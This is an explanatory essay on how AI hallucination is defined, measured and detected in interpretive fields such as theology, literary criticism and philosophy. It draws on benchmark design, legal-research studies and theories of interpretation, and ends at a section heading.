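# Detecting AI Hallucination in Theology, Literature and Philosophy, Where Interpretation Is Contested

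## What counts as a hallucination, and what do benchmarks assume?

Some of what large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write is false or made up. Researchers call this hallucination and usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with stored answers. Benchmarks work well for questions like the year of a battle, but less well for theology, religious law, literary study and philosophy, because competent readers in those fields disagree about the same text.

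A student might ask a chatbot what Augustine taught about free will, and whether he was right. Augustine (354–430), a bishop in Roman North Africa, finished his dialogue *On Free Choice of the Will* around 395. He later argued against the followers of Pelagius, who held that people can choose the good by their own powers. Augustine replied that fallen human beings cannot turn to God unless God's grace moves them first. All of this is documented, but specialists disagree about whether he gave up his early view or only worked out what it implied. When he reread the dialogue near the end of his life, he denied that it gave the Pelagians any support. Christians have argued since the fifth century about whether he was right.

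An ordinary benchmark works poorly for this question because its designers have to store one answer. If they store "he changed his mind", a chatbot that argues for continuity gets the same mark as one that invents a treatise. The second half of the question has no answer that a Calvinist, a Catholic and an atheist would all accept.

People do ask chatbots such questions. ChatGPT gets 70 million requests about religion a week, according to an OpenAI analysis summarised in The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026). About 45% of them concern Islam and 34% Christianity, and some 22 million a week concern the study of religious texts. OpenAI's researchers wrote that users want to understand "how their traditions approach particular questions", which is close to what the student wants to know about Augustine. The figures are less useful for small religions because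 OpenAI has left unclear how it recognises and counts requests about minority faiths, as Tejeda y Moreno (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*.

Nearly half of practising American Christians told the research firm Barna that they would trust AI with their spiritual growth, but asking about faith ranked near the bottom of what they use it for. In a survey of 442 Protestant pastors reported by Christianity Daily, more than 41% used AI in Bible study or sermon preparation, so an invented quotation can reach a whole congregation. Purpose-built religious chatbots have existed since at least 2023. That year, according to Scientific American's *God Chatbots Offer Spiritual Insights on Demand. What Could Go Wrong?*, a student in Kolkata launched QuranGPT, and traffic crashed it within seven hours. By June 2026, all major religions had such chatbots,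 according to Asia Times (2026).

### Definitions

The everyday definition of hallucination is broad. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) describes hallucinations as outputs that appear plausible but contain fabricated or inaccurate information. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early work on language processing used the word more narrowly, for content unfaithful to a source the program was given, such as a detail in a summary that the original article lacks. The word spread to false statements about the world once people began to question LLMs without supplying a document.

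A model can commit either of these failures without the other. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of how benchmarks for detecting hallucination differ, call the first a failure of faithfulness and the second a failure of factuality. Suppose the student pastes in a textbook chapter that misdates Augustine's dialogue to 410. A chatbot that repeats 410 is faithful to the chapter but factually wrong, while one that silently writes 395 is factually right but makes a claim the chapter doesn't support. Belikova and Rykov also allow for evidence that neither supports nor contradicts a statement but leaves it undetermined, as happens with many statements in contested fields. For example, a Lutheran catechism can show whether an answer reports Lutheran teaching faithfully, but it can't settle whether that teaching is true for a reader who isn't Lutheran.

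Kim and colleagues argue that hallucination should be defined more strictly, as a *confident* error, meaning one in a response that does not explicitly express uncertainty. Under this definition, neither "I don't know" nor "I am not sure, but maybe 410" is a hallucination, because both give the reader a reason to check. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025 and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

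Together, these definitions give a usable one: a hallucination is content that a model states with confidence although it is false, invented or unsupported by the sources it relies on. The confidence condition needs careful application in the humanities, where writers customarily hedge. A model that writes "Some scholars have suggested that Augustine never changed his mind" is tentative about Augustine, but it states as fact that such scholars exist. If it then names two scholars it has made up, it has hallucinated despite the hedge.

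### From question to score

SimpleQA shows the usual procedure in its simplest form. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues built it at OpenAI from short factual questions, each written to have "a single, indisputable answer" (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024). They collected the questions adversarially against GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to make the test hard. According to *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark that draws on SimpleQA, the set has 4,326 questions on subjects such as science, history and entertainment.

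Benchmark designers store a reference answer, also called the gold answer, with each question. The model under test replies without seeing it, and a grader compares the two. Grading thousands of replies by hand is slow and expensive, so most benchmarks now use an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the replies by written instructions. *Cortex* (2026) prints a typical set of these instructions. The judge receives the question, the gold answer and the candidate answer, and returns one letter. A means correct. B means incorrect, which covers answers that are "wrong, incomplete, contradictory", or that add a false claim. C means not attempted, which covers refusals, statements that the model does not know, and replies too vague to assert anything.

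Small differences in these instructions change what the score measures. The C grade in the *Cortex* scheme includes expressions of uncertainty. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026), the judge must mark a false statement "incorrect" even when the model prefaces it with "I think" or "although I'm not sure". So a hedged mistake about Augustine could count as an abstention on one test and an error on another, and under Kim and colleagues' definition it would not be a hallucination at all. The judge in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination* does accept different ways of stating the same fact, including misspelt names and numbers that match the gold answer after rounding.

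Benchmarks then turn the grades into rates. *HalluLens* describes three measures for SimpleQA: the share of all questions the model got right, the share of attempted questions it got right, and the F-score. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the first two, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which stays low if either is low. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 40 wrong and abstains on 20, its overall accuracy is 40%, its accuracy on attempted questions is 50%, and its F-score is about 44%. If it instead guesses on those 20 and gets 4 right, its overall accuracy rises to 44%, its accuracy on attempted questions falls to 44%, and its F-score hardly changes, but its confident errors increase from 40 to 56. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark with the same grading scheme, confirms the pattern: guessing is the best strategy for overall accuracy, while accuracy on attempted questions rewards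 abstaining. Overall accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how much a model makes up.

SimpleQA's answers are a few words long. An answer about Augustine runs to paragraphs, and a single verdict on the whole would hide where it went wrong. Many evaluators therefore split a long answer into separate claims and check each one. Here is how that might go for the student's question:

- Augustine wrote *On Free Choice of the Will*.
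- He finished it around 395.
- He later taught that fallen people cannot turn to God without grace.
- In doing so he abandoned his earlier view.
- He was right to abandon it.

Suppose the reference answer favours continuity, and the judge counts any unsupported claim as an error. The last two claims fail, so the hallucination rate is two in five, or 40%. If the splitting program treats title and date as one claim, the rate becomes two in four, or 50%. If it keeps all the claims separate but drops the last as unverifiable, the rate is one in four, or 25%, and if it also drops the claim about abandonment, the rate is zero. All four rates come from the same chatbot answer. Belikova and Rykov point out that the rules for splitting and filtering determine which units are scored and what number the evaluator divides by, so two claim-based rates are comparable only if the evaluators split in the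 same way.

Other evaluators mark the hallucinated stretch of text instead, but the results depend on how they draw its boundaries. In an illustration by Belikova and Rykov, the same detector output scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotators marked errors by character, word, named entity or sentence. They also examined 6,280 pairs of differing human annotations on ordinary model outputs. In 22.3% of the pairs, one annotator had marked a narrower stretch inside the other's. Evaluators therefore face some disagreement even before questions of interpretation arise.

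### Three assumptions

The procedure assumes that each question has one right answer, that the reference answer contains it, and that any answer that departs from the reference is wrong. These assumptions do no harm in SimpleQA, because Wei and colleagues wrote the questions to satisfy them. They become risky when someone applies the format to questions that can't be written to satisfy them.

Most refinements of the format have dealt with grading. *The FACTS Leaderboard* adds an "unknown" label for cases where the judge cannot tell whether the response and the gold answer agree, but it has no label for doubt about the gold answer itself. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) goes further. For questions with several valid answers, it instructs the judge to check the response against a supplied context as well as the reference. This drops the assumption of one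 right answer but relies more on the supplied material, so a sound reading that neither the context nor the reference mentions can still be marked as a mistake. Even the test that Kim and colleagues use to sort hallucinations into types starts from a question with a gold answer.

Three terms help explain why interpretive fields strain this arrangement. *Exegesis* is the close explanation of what a text, especially a sacred one, means, based on its language, setting and context. A *doctrine* is a teaching that a religious body holds and expects its members to accept. A *tradition* is a community of readers that lasts for generations, with its own authoritative texts and teachers and its own rules for arguing from them. The four surviving schools of law in Sunni Islam, for example, can draw different rulings from the same verse.

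Interpreters disagree about Isaiah 7:14. The Hebrew says that an *almah*, usually translated "young woman", will bear a son. The ancient Greek translation has *parthenos*, "virgin", and the Gospel of Matthew quotes the verse in that form in its account of Jesus's birth. Anyone with the texts can check those facts. Jewish commentators and many modern biblical scholars take the verse to be about a woman of Isaiah's own time, while Christian tradition has long read it as a prophecy of Christ. A benchmark that stored either reading as the gold answer would mark many competent readers wrong.

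The problem differs by field. Most believers think a doctrinal question has one right answer. A Catholic and a Baptist who disagree about baptising infants agree that one of them is mistaken. Philosophers often think the same about their own disputes, such as whether free will could exist in a world where earlier causes fix every event. On such questions, a benchmark can't safely assume that its reference contains the right answer, because whoever wrote the reference had to take a side. Literary critics may doubt that there is a single answer to find. Some readers of Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw* think the ghosts are real, others think the governess imagines them, and others think James built the story so that nobody could decide.

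Belikova and Rykov limit their subject to "truth-evaluable content", meaning statements that can be true or false. That would exclude much literary criticism, but it would not clearly exclude "Augustine was right", which may well be true or false even though no agreed evidence shows which. Shao notes that AI tools often answer questions even when no credible ground truth exists. She also cites a study in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's academic references were hallucinated, but that study used scientific topics with a broad, settled consensus, so we shouldn't expect the figure to hold for theological disputes about grace.

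The most damaging assumption is that any departure from the stored answer is an error, because it merges cases that a teacher would treat differently. Imagine that the stored answer says Augustine changed his mind, and that three chatbots deny it. One quotes a letter that Augustine never wrote. Another relies on *The Bondage of the Will*, a real book that Martin Luther published in 1525. The third argues for continuity from passages that do appear in the early dialogue, as some respectable scholars do. The first answer contains an invention, the second a mistake and the third a legitimate reading, but a judge comparing conclusions would mark all three incorrect. The *Cortex* scheme also has no obvious place for a chatbot that sets out what Augustine taught and then declines to say whether he was right. The judge might mark that answer incorrect because it is incomplete, or might mark it not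 attempted, although many teachers of theology would answer the same way.

A response that matches the reference answer can also contain a hallucination. A chatbot might reach the reference answer's conclusion about Augustine through a quotation it made up. Its response combines claims that a source exists, that it contains certain words, that Augustine held a view, that the text supports the reading and that the view is correct, but the reference answer covers only some of these. A judge given only the question, the reference answer and the chatbot's response has no copy of Augustine to check the quotation against, and can easily mark the response correct.

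## Which parts of an interpretive answer can be checked?

A judge with Augustine's works to hand could settle some claims in a chatbot's answer within minutes and others not at all, depending on what kind of claim each one is. An interpretive answer can contain five kinds:

| Kind of claim | What it asserts | What decides it | Who can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The work, chapter or page exists | Library catalogues, tables of contents, scholarly editions | Anyone with access to them |
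| Wording | The quoted words are in it | The passage itself, in the original or a named translation | Anyone who reads the language |
| Attribution | This author, school or church taught this | The author's writings or the body's official statements | Someone who knows the author or tradition, whether or not they agree with it |
| Support | The cited text bears this reading | The passage, its context and the exact claim attached to it | A careful reader in plain cases, a specialist in hard ones |
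| Correctness | The reading or doctrine is right | Evidence and argument, which competent readers may weigh differently | Sometimes nobody whose verdict all sides would accept |

A document may exist even though the provision or quotation cited from it does not, as Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) note in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*. They want benchmark designers to state what their existence checks cover. Translation also makes a quotation's wording harder to check. A chatbot's own translation of Augustine's Latin may match no published version and still be accurate, so the evaluator has to check it against the Latin.

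Attribution and support are easy to confuse. If a chatbot correctly reports what Augustine taught and cites the wrong book for it, the attribution is true but the cited book doesn't support it. An evaluator who only confirms that the book exists will miss this error. Readers miss it too, because a citation makes an answer look well founded, and checking whether it is can take substantial independent analysis, as *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) warns about legal research.

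### Claims about what a tradition teaches

The Catholic Church teaches that the bread and wine of the Eucharist become Christ's body and blood. John Calvin, the sixteenth-century Protestant reformer, denied that they change in this way. No document could settle that dispute for both sides, but readers can check what Calvin taught. If a chatbot writes that he taught the Catholic doctrine, they can look at book 4, chapter 17 of his *Institutes*, where he argues against it. Catholics and Calvinists will both mark the chatbot's sentence false, even if they disagree about whether Calvin was right.

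"Calvin taught that the bread changes" is a tradition-relative claim, meaning it is about what a named school, church or interpreter holds. It has the form "according to T, p". It is true exactly when T holds p, whether p itself is true, false or impossible to settle.

Many theological claims that look uncheckable are claims about sources. In the student's answer about Augustine, these include the claims about what he wrote, when he finished it and what he later taught. The claim that he abandoned his earlier view is also about sources, although specialists read them differently. Only the claim that "he was right" goes beyond the sources. An evaluator who rejects the whole answer because theology is a matter of opinion therefore discards claims that a librarian or historian could check.

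*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) counts invented rulings and misattributed scholarly opinions as hallucinations, even though valid rulings differ between schools of Islamic law.

The evaluator has to notice whose belief a sentence reports, if anyone's. "Catholics believe that the bread becomes Christ's body" correctly reports official Catholic teaching. "Christians believe that the bread becomes Christ's body" is false as a general statement, as Calvin's *Institutes* shows. "The bread becomes Christ's body" names no believers, so it is a claim about the bread itself rather than about what a tradition teaches.

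An answer can also pass every check on its sources and still be poor scholarship. Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, imagines a historical report whose citations are all genuine and support the sentences attached to them. But its author takes the main causal judgment from another historian without working through the evidence against it. Jing treats checkable sources as the minimum that readers should ask of an interpretation, which seems right. A chatbot that invents its sources doesn't meet that minimum.

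### An answer with five errors

Anselm (about 1033–1109), a monk in Normandy who later became archbishop of Canterbury, wrote a short book, the *Proslogion*, around 1078. In its second chapter he argues that God exists. He says God is something than which nothing greater can be thought. If this existed only in the mind, we could think of it as existing in reality too, which would be greater. But nothing greater than it can be thought, so it must exist in reality.

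The following answer about Anselm is an illustration, written to contain one error of each kind. No chatbot produced it.

> In the *Proslogion*, Anselm argues that God must exist, and he sums up the argument in chapter 30. In chapter 2 he defines God as "that which is greater than everything". He gives the example of a perfect island, which must exist because a real island is better than an imaginary one. He also explains in chapter 3 that God is merciful without feeling sorrow. The psalm he quotes, about the fool who denies God, is itself a proof that God exists.

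**Existence.** The *Proslogion* has 26 chapters, so there is no chapter 30. A program that looked up only the title would pass this citation.

**Wording.** Anselm's phrase in chapter 2 is "something than which nothing greater can be thought". Gaunilo, a monk who wrote objections soon after the book appeared, restated the argument in terms of what is "greater than everything". Anselm replied that he had never argued that way and that the change weakened the argument.

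**Attribution.** Gaunilo came up with the island example to argue against Anselm. He said that if Anselm's argument worked, it would also prove that the most excellent island imaginable exists. Anselm had Gaunilo's objections and his own reply copied together with the *Proslogion*, and modern editions usually print all three. A program that searched such a volume would find the island example and could easily credit it to Anselm, whose name is on the cover.

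**Support.** Anselm did hold that God is merciful without feeling sorrow, but he explains this in chapter 8. In chapter 3, he argues that God cannot even be thought not to exist. The attribution is true and the cited chapter exists, but that chapter doesn't support the claim.

**Correctness.** The psalm is Psalm 14, numbered 13 in Anselm's Latin Bible. After quoting the fool, the psalmist complains of corruption and of evildoers who devour the people. He offers no argument for God's existence in any of the psalm's seven verses, so Jewish, Christian and atheist readers can all reject the chatbot's reading. If the answer had ended with "Anselm's argument is sound", readers could not have settled the matter by consulting the psalm or the *Proslogion*, because philosophers still dispute it. Only some claims about correctness can therefore be checked decisively.

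### When attribution is hard

It is usually easier to find out what someone taught than whether it is true, and the argument so far depends on this. But some sources make attribution difficult.

Some interpretive answers depend on disputed authorship. The First Letter to Timothy, in the New Testament, contains an instruction that women should not teach. The letter bears Paul's name, but most critical scholars think a later follower wrote it, while many conservative scholars defend Paul's authorship. The claim "Paul forbade women to teach" assumes that Paul wrote the letter. An answer can avoid that assumption by saying "The First Letter to Timothy, written in Paul's name, forbids women to teach," although readers still argue about how widely the instruction was meant to apply.

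People within a tradition may also disagree about whether its reports are authentic. Muslims have long quoted the hadith (a report of something Muhammad said or did) "Seek knowledge, even as far as China". The eleventh-century collector al-Bayhaqi recorded it but called its chains of transmission weak, and the twelfth-century scholar Ibn al-Jawzi classed it as a forgery. A chatbot that writes "Muhammad said" takes a side in this dispute. It could instead write that al-Bayhaqi recorded the saying with a weak chain, which anyone with his collection can check.

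Other errors come from mistaking who is speaking. "Better to reign in Hell than serve in Heaven" is a line from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, but Satan speaks it. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, opens each article of his *Summa Theologiae* with objections that he goes on to answer, so "It seems that God does not exist" is a genuine quotation from the article in which he gives five arguments that God does exist. Legal research tools make the same mistake. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports that one tool credited a court with recognising players' property rights in a video game, when the court was only describing an announcement by the company in the case.

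Finally, authors change their minds. Around 394 Augustine wrote that the faith by which people first believe is their own doing. More than thirty years later, in *On the Predestination of the Saints*, he said that this had been a mistake and that faith too is a gift of God. Specialists may disagree about free will in his early dialogue, but he stated this change of view explicitly. The claim "Augustine taught that faith begins with us" therefore needs a date, because it is true only of his earlier view. The same problem arises in law when a precedent is overruled. Magesh and colleagues found that one tool presented a rule as good law and cited as its authority the very decision that had overturned it.

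These cases show that even attribution involves some interpretation, because someone has to decide which text counts, who is speaking in it and when. Paraphrase adds another decision. Many textbooks say that Anselm treated existence as a perfection, a quality that makes a thing better. He never puts it in those words in the *Proslogion*, and commentators disagree about whether his argument needs the idea.

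An interpretive claim is easier to check when it names the source or the interpreter, because the question is then closer to what someone wrote than to whose reading is right. An evaluator can check "According to this commentator, Anselm treats existence as a perfection" in the commentator's book, and a modern commentator has usually stated the point outright. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose something similar for law, with evaluators recording the jurisdiction, the date and the legal status of the source alongside each claim. An evaluator in the humanities could record the text, the speaker, the date and the tradition.

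They would also count a lawyer's argument as properly supported even if it would lose in court, as long as the writer states the current law accurately, marks the argument as an argument and discloses the authorities against it. Where authorities conflict, their evaluators can mark a claim "unsettled". A minority reading of Augustine deserves the same treatment. If the chatbot's answer labels it a minority reading, names someone who defends it and includes the main objection, a specialist who doesn't accept the reading can still accept the chatbot's description of it.

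A chatbot can correctly name who holds each view and still mislead the user about which views are widely held, because some scholar has defended almost every reading of a famous text.

### Two earlier schemes

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard for judging whether a source supports a sentence, separately from whether the sentence is true. The standard is called "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. A system has to supply a passage P along with its sentence *s*, and the sentence meets the standard if an ordinary reader would agree that "according to P, *s*". A tradition-relative claim has the same form, but it names a tradition instead of a passage.

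The meaning of a sentence often depends on what came before it, so the reader first has to fill in the context. In the paper's example, a chatbot has been discussing the first solo album by George Harrison of the Beatles and adds "he was 25 years old". The reader expands this to "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released", then compares it with a passage that gives his date of birth and the album's release date. The passage doesn't have to state his age, because the reader can work it out from the two dates.

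Rashkin and colleagues deliberately did not assess whether the passage was true, and suggested a separate test for source quality. Their annotators first judged whether they could understand the output, without seeing the source. They then judged whether the source fully supported it. Five people rated each output. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on support, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.69 to 0.79 across four datasets. Agreement with experts was lower, at 0.54 and 0.61 on the two datasets that experts also rated.

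In one set of conversations based on Wikipedia, the source passage fully supported only 15.6% of the understandable stored reference answers. This is another reason not to assume that an answer that matches the reference is well sourced.

AIS is better suited to news summaries than to texts like Anselm's, because its annotators were trained in the task but had no specialist knowledge. The instructions let them set aside any source that required expertise to understand, as theological and philosophical sources often do.

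Lawyers needed a scheme for specialist sources. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) put 14 kinds of question about US federal court cases to four general-purpose models. The easiest was whether a case exists. Harder ones asked for a quotation from the opinion or for the case's central holding, the legal principle it established. On questions with answers in legal databases, hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Meta's Llama 2. The models did best on whether a case exists, partly because they tended to answer "yes" about any case.

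No database stored the central holdings, so Dahl and colleagues asked each model about them twice and used GPT-4 to look for contradictions, since two contradictory answers can't both be right. They estimated that the models hallucinated on at least 63% of these questions. The true figure could be higher because this method misses mistakes that a model repeats.

Legal publishers were meanwhile selling research tools built on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant documents and the model writes its answer from them. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues, a team that overlapped with Dahl and colleagues, tested three of these tools on 202 questions and marked the answers separately for correctness and grounding.

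Magesh and colleagues gave the example of a tool asked whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The correct answer was "yes", and it was *grounded* if the tool cited *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that recognised the right. It was *misgrounded* if the tool cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case that concerns police questioning and does not support the claim. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was either incorrect or misgrounded. If the only test were whether the cited case exists, they pointed out, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would count as free of hallucinations.

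By this definition, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. The third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated on just over one in six, but gave incomplete answers to more than 60%, which left it fewer chances to be wrong. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4, which had no documents to search, hallucinated on 43%.

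The marks were fairly reliable. A fourth person re-marked 48 of the answers without seeing the original marks, and the two sets of marks had a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.77.

Evaluators in theology can't copy the scheme unchanged, because Magesh and colleagues judged grounding only for answers they had already found correct. If nobody can say whether Augustine was right about grace, an evaluator who followed that order would never check the citations in an answer about it. Evaluators in theology need to grade grounding separately, even when they can't judge correctness.

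*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), a paper on legal hallucination rates, contains a misgrounded citation of this study. It cites the study as "finding fabricated citations in 17–33% of responses". The source is real and relevant, but those percentages also include false statements and genuine citations that do not support their claims.

They are also old, since the tools date from the spring of 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in applying the results to current products. Newer evidence is mixed. For *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models. The share of hallucinated citations fell from around 25% in early models to 1.23% in the best mid-2024 version, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. They counted only citations that led to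 no real case or to a case with a different name. These rates exclude misgrounded citations, so they are not comparable with the 17% to 33%.

Courts are seeing more AI hallucinations. A public tracker cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) has counted 2,203 cases involving them, more than half (1,264) from 2026.

Liu and colleagues also planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs and asked models with search tools to find them. GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbering. Only about 41% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error.

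Some false alarms came from gaps in the records. The test included 132 genuine citations that a free database of court opinions did not return. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, while GPT-5, which more often searched elsewhere, flagged 25%. For the same reason, a model could easily flag a genuine citation to a medieval sermon that survives only in manuscript.

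## What makes an interpretation wrong?

A reader could check every quotation in an essay on a poem and still not know whether the essay interprets the poem correctly. Hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, addresses that question. It began as guidance for people who had to explain scripture, laws and ancient literature. Its best-known twentieth-century theorists disagree about what can make an interpretation wrong, so evaluators who followed different theorists would mark different things as mistakes.

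### One short poem

William Wordsworth wrote "A slumber did my spirit seal" in Germany, most likely in late 1798. In the first four of its eight lines, the speaker remembers having no fears for someone who seemed beyond the reach of "earthly years". In the last four, she is dead. She neither hears nor sees, and the earth's daily turning carries her round "with rocks and stones and trees". Wordsworth doesn't name her here, but critics call her Lucy, after the girl in other poems he wrote around the same time.

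The critic Cleanth Brooks found the ending horrifying, because earthly time now holds Lucy in its "most powerful and horrible image". F. W. Bateson found it consoling. He wrote that Lucy "is actually more alive now that she is dead", since she has become part of the life of nature. Both critics rely on the same rocks, stones and trees, but Brooks takes them as dead matter and Bateson as living things.

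In *Objective Interpretation* (1960), the American theorist E. D. Hirsch used this disagreement to argue that an interpretation can be correct or incorrect. He complained that critics had merged finding out what a text means with deciding what it means "to us, today". For Hirsch, the first task is about *meaning*, which is what the author meant by the words and never changes. The second is about *significance*, the relation between that meaning and something else, such as a reader's life or a later period, so it changes all the time.

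Samuel Taylor Coleridge, Wordsworth's friend and one of the poem's first readers, learned in April 1799 that his baby son had died. He copied the poem into his reply to the friend who had sent the news. *What Interpretive Divergence Can Teach Literary Semantics*, Pettersson's study of the critical quarrel over the poem, describes this episode. In Hirsch's terms, the poem had gained a new significance for Coleridge, but Wordsworth's meaning stayed the same.

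Nobody can look into Wordsworth's mind, so Hirsch asked interpreters to rank readings by probability. A reading had to be possible in the language of the author's time, account for every part of the text, suit its genre and make coherent sense of the whole. Coherence is a weak test by itself because of the hermeneutic circle. Readers understand the parts of a text through some idea of the whole, and they get that idea from the parts. A reader who starts with a wrong guess can therefore find that every detail seems to confirm it. According to Nagao (1991), in *On Authorial Intention*, Hirsch's theory guards against this by having interpreters check a guess against the parts of the text whose interpretation depends on it least, and compare it with rival guesses.

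Brooks and Bateson both offer coherent readings, so Hirsch looked for evidence about the poet. He argued that Wordsworth probably thought of rocks and trees as "deeply alive" when he wrote the poem, and that bitterness was foreign to his outlook in those years. Hirsch therefore concluded that Bateson's reading was more probable. An evaluator who agreed could mark Brooks's reading as probably mistaken, but would need much stronger evidence to mark it as certainly mistaken.

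Hirsch's evidence was thin. Pettersson points out that he offered few biographical details and credited Bateson with an argument about Wordsworth's outlook that Bateson had not made. Hirsch later conceded that a thorough examination "might reverse the verdict", or might show that the evidence allowed no clear choice. Pettersson finds better support for a qualified version of Bateson's view in "Tintern Abbey", which Wordsworth had written only months earlier. In that poem, Wordsworth describes "a motion and a spirit" that "rolls through all things", which makes the rolling earth of the shorter poem seem less like a tomb.

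Brooks's and Bateson's famous readings may also both be wrong. Hugh Sykes Davies proposed that "she" refers to "my spirit", in which case the poem has no dead girl. Nagao calls this reading implausible but strangely coherent, and values it because critics had got used to choosing between the other two.

### Does the author decide?

Hirsch was arguing against a view that had dominated American criticism since the 1940s. In "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946), the critic W. K. Wimsatt and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley argued that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a work's success. They reasoned that if the poet did what he intended, readers can see it in the poem, and if he didn't, his intention describes something the poem lacks.

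Wimsatt and Beardsley accepted plenty of historical evidence, including grammar, dictionaries and the history of a word's senses, which they counted as public because it was open to any reader. They distrusted private evidence, such as a letter or a remark in conversation about what the poet had in mind. One of their examples is an early seventeenth-century poem in which John Donne writes that "moving of th' earth" brings harm and fear. A scholar who knew of Donne's interest in the new astronomy took this as a reference to the earth's motion around the sun. Wimsatt and Beardsley replied that an earthquake frightens people by shaking the ground, and the earth's motion around the sun does not. They thought the scholar had let Donne's private interests override the ordinary sense of the words.

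An evaluator who followed Wimsatt could mark a reading wrong if it gave a word a sense that it didn't have in the author's language, but not merely because the author denied the reading. A. E. Housman's poem "1887" is about Queen Victoria's jubilee and the soldiers who died in her service. When Frank Harris praised it for mocking patriotism, Housman angrily denied that he had meant to do so. Wimsatt set the denial aside because it clashed with the details of the poem and with the sceptical tone of Housman's other work. Nagao notes that this tone is itself evidence about the author, and that Hirsch would have used it in the same way.

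In a note to *Objective Interpretation*, Hirsch also agreed with the other side that an author's private associations are not part of a text's meaning, which includes only what readers could understand under the norms of the language. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether to use the poet's beliefs to choose a reading in cases like "A slumber", where the language permits more than one.

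Hirsch objected to Wimsatt and Beardsley that, without the author, critics have no way to choose between readings. Teachers who followed them seem to have felt this difficulty. The critic Robert Scholes, whom Nagao quotes, accused these teachers of hiding authors' names and dates from students while relying on that knowledge themselves. Wimsatt and Beardsley could answer that a critic does not always have to choose. If the words support two readings equally well, a critic who reports the ambiguity has described the poem correctly.

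In the 1980s the intentionalists Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels went further than Hirsch, arguing that there is no language without an intention behind it. If waves left marks on a beach that looked exactly like Wordsworth's poem, they argued, the marks would only resemble words. Even if Knapp and Michaels are right, their argument doesn't help an evaluator choose between Brooks and Bateson. Pettersson similarly objects that their theory offers interpreters almost no help in practice.

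### Doctrines an author could not have held

Evidence about an author is more decisive when it shows what he could not have meant. The historian Quentin Skinner made this point about political thought in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969), where he discusses Marsilius of Padua, who finished his *Defender of the Peace* in 1324. Marsilius compared the executive role of a ruler with the legislative role of a sovereign people. Modern readers know a similar-sounding doctrine, the separation of powers, which holds that political freedom depends on keeping the executive and the legislature apart. Scholars therefore debated whether Marsilius had held the doctrine, and even whether he had founded it.

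Skinner thought the debate made no sense. He traced the doctrine to the idea that Rome's change from republic to empire showed the danger of giving all power to one authority. Writers first put this idea forward some two centuries after Marsilius died, so he couldn't have known it. Marsilius took his own remarks from Aristotle's *Politics*, and they were not about political freedom. Skinner criticised even the scholars who denied that Marsilius held the doctrine, because they argued only from his text. In his view, they should have pointed out that Marsilius could not have meant to join a debate that did not yet exist.

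Skinner's principle is that a description of what an author was doing is wrong if the author could not have understood it as a description of what he was doing. An evaluator can apply this without settling any deep question about Marsilius. "Marsilius distinguished the ruler's role from the people's" is a fair report. "Marsilius founded the doctrine of the separation of powers" is a misattributed teaching, as a historian can show from the dates of the later debate. Calling him a forerunner is also wrong if it implies he was working towards the later idea. Skinner mocked historians who praised past thinkers for "anticipating" later ones, and observed that John Locke can hardly have intended to anticipate the philosophy of George Berkeley, who was a teenager when Locke died.

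Skinner also warned historians against making authors seem more consistent than they were, since an author who appears to contradict himself may actually have done so. Locke, for example, defended a markedly authoritarian politics in his early writings, yet historians went on describing his political thought as simply liberal.

Skinner's positive method was more ambitious. He wanted historians to work out everything an author could have been doing by writing certain words for a certain audience, then identify what the author was actually doing, such as arguing, mocking or joking. Critics have attacked this method. Lamb, in *Quentin Skinner’s Revised Historical Contextualism*, argues that Skinner's arguments don't support it and share flaws with the approaches he criticised. John Keane, in his essay *More Theses on the Philosophy of History*, objects that Skinner treats language as "transparent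 wrappings" around intentions, as if authors fully controlled what their words convey.

The warning about Marsilius holds up fairly well against both criticisms. An evaluator can reject a reading that attributes to him a doctrine unavailable in 1324 without knowing everything he intended or assuming that he controlled every implication of his words. A philosopher may still ask what his argument would imply for a modern constitution, as long as the answer doesn't claim that he thought of that implication himself.

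### What readers bring with them

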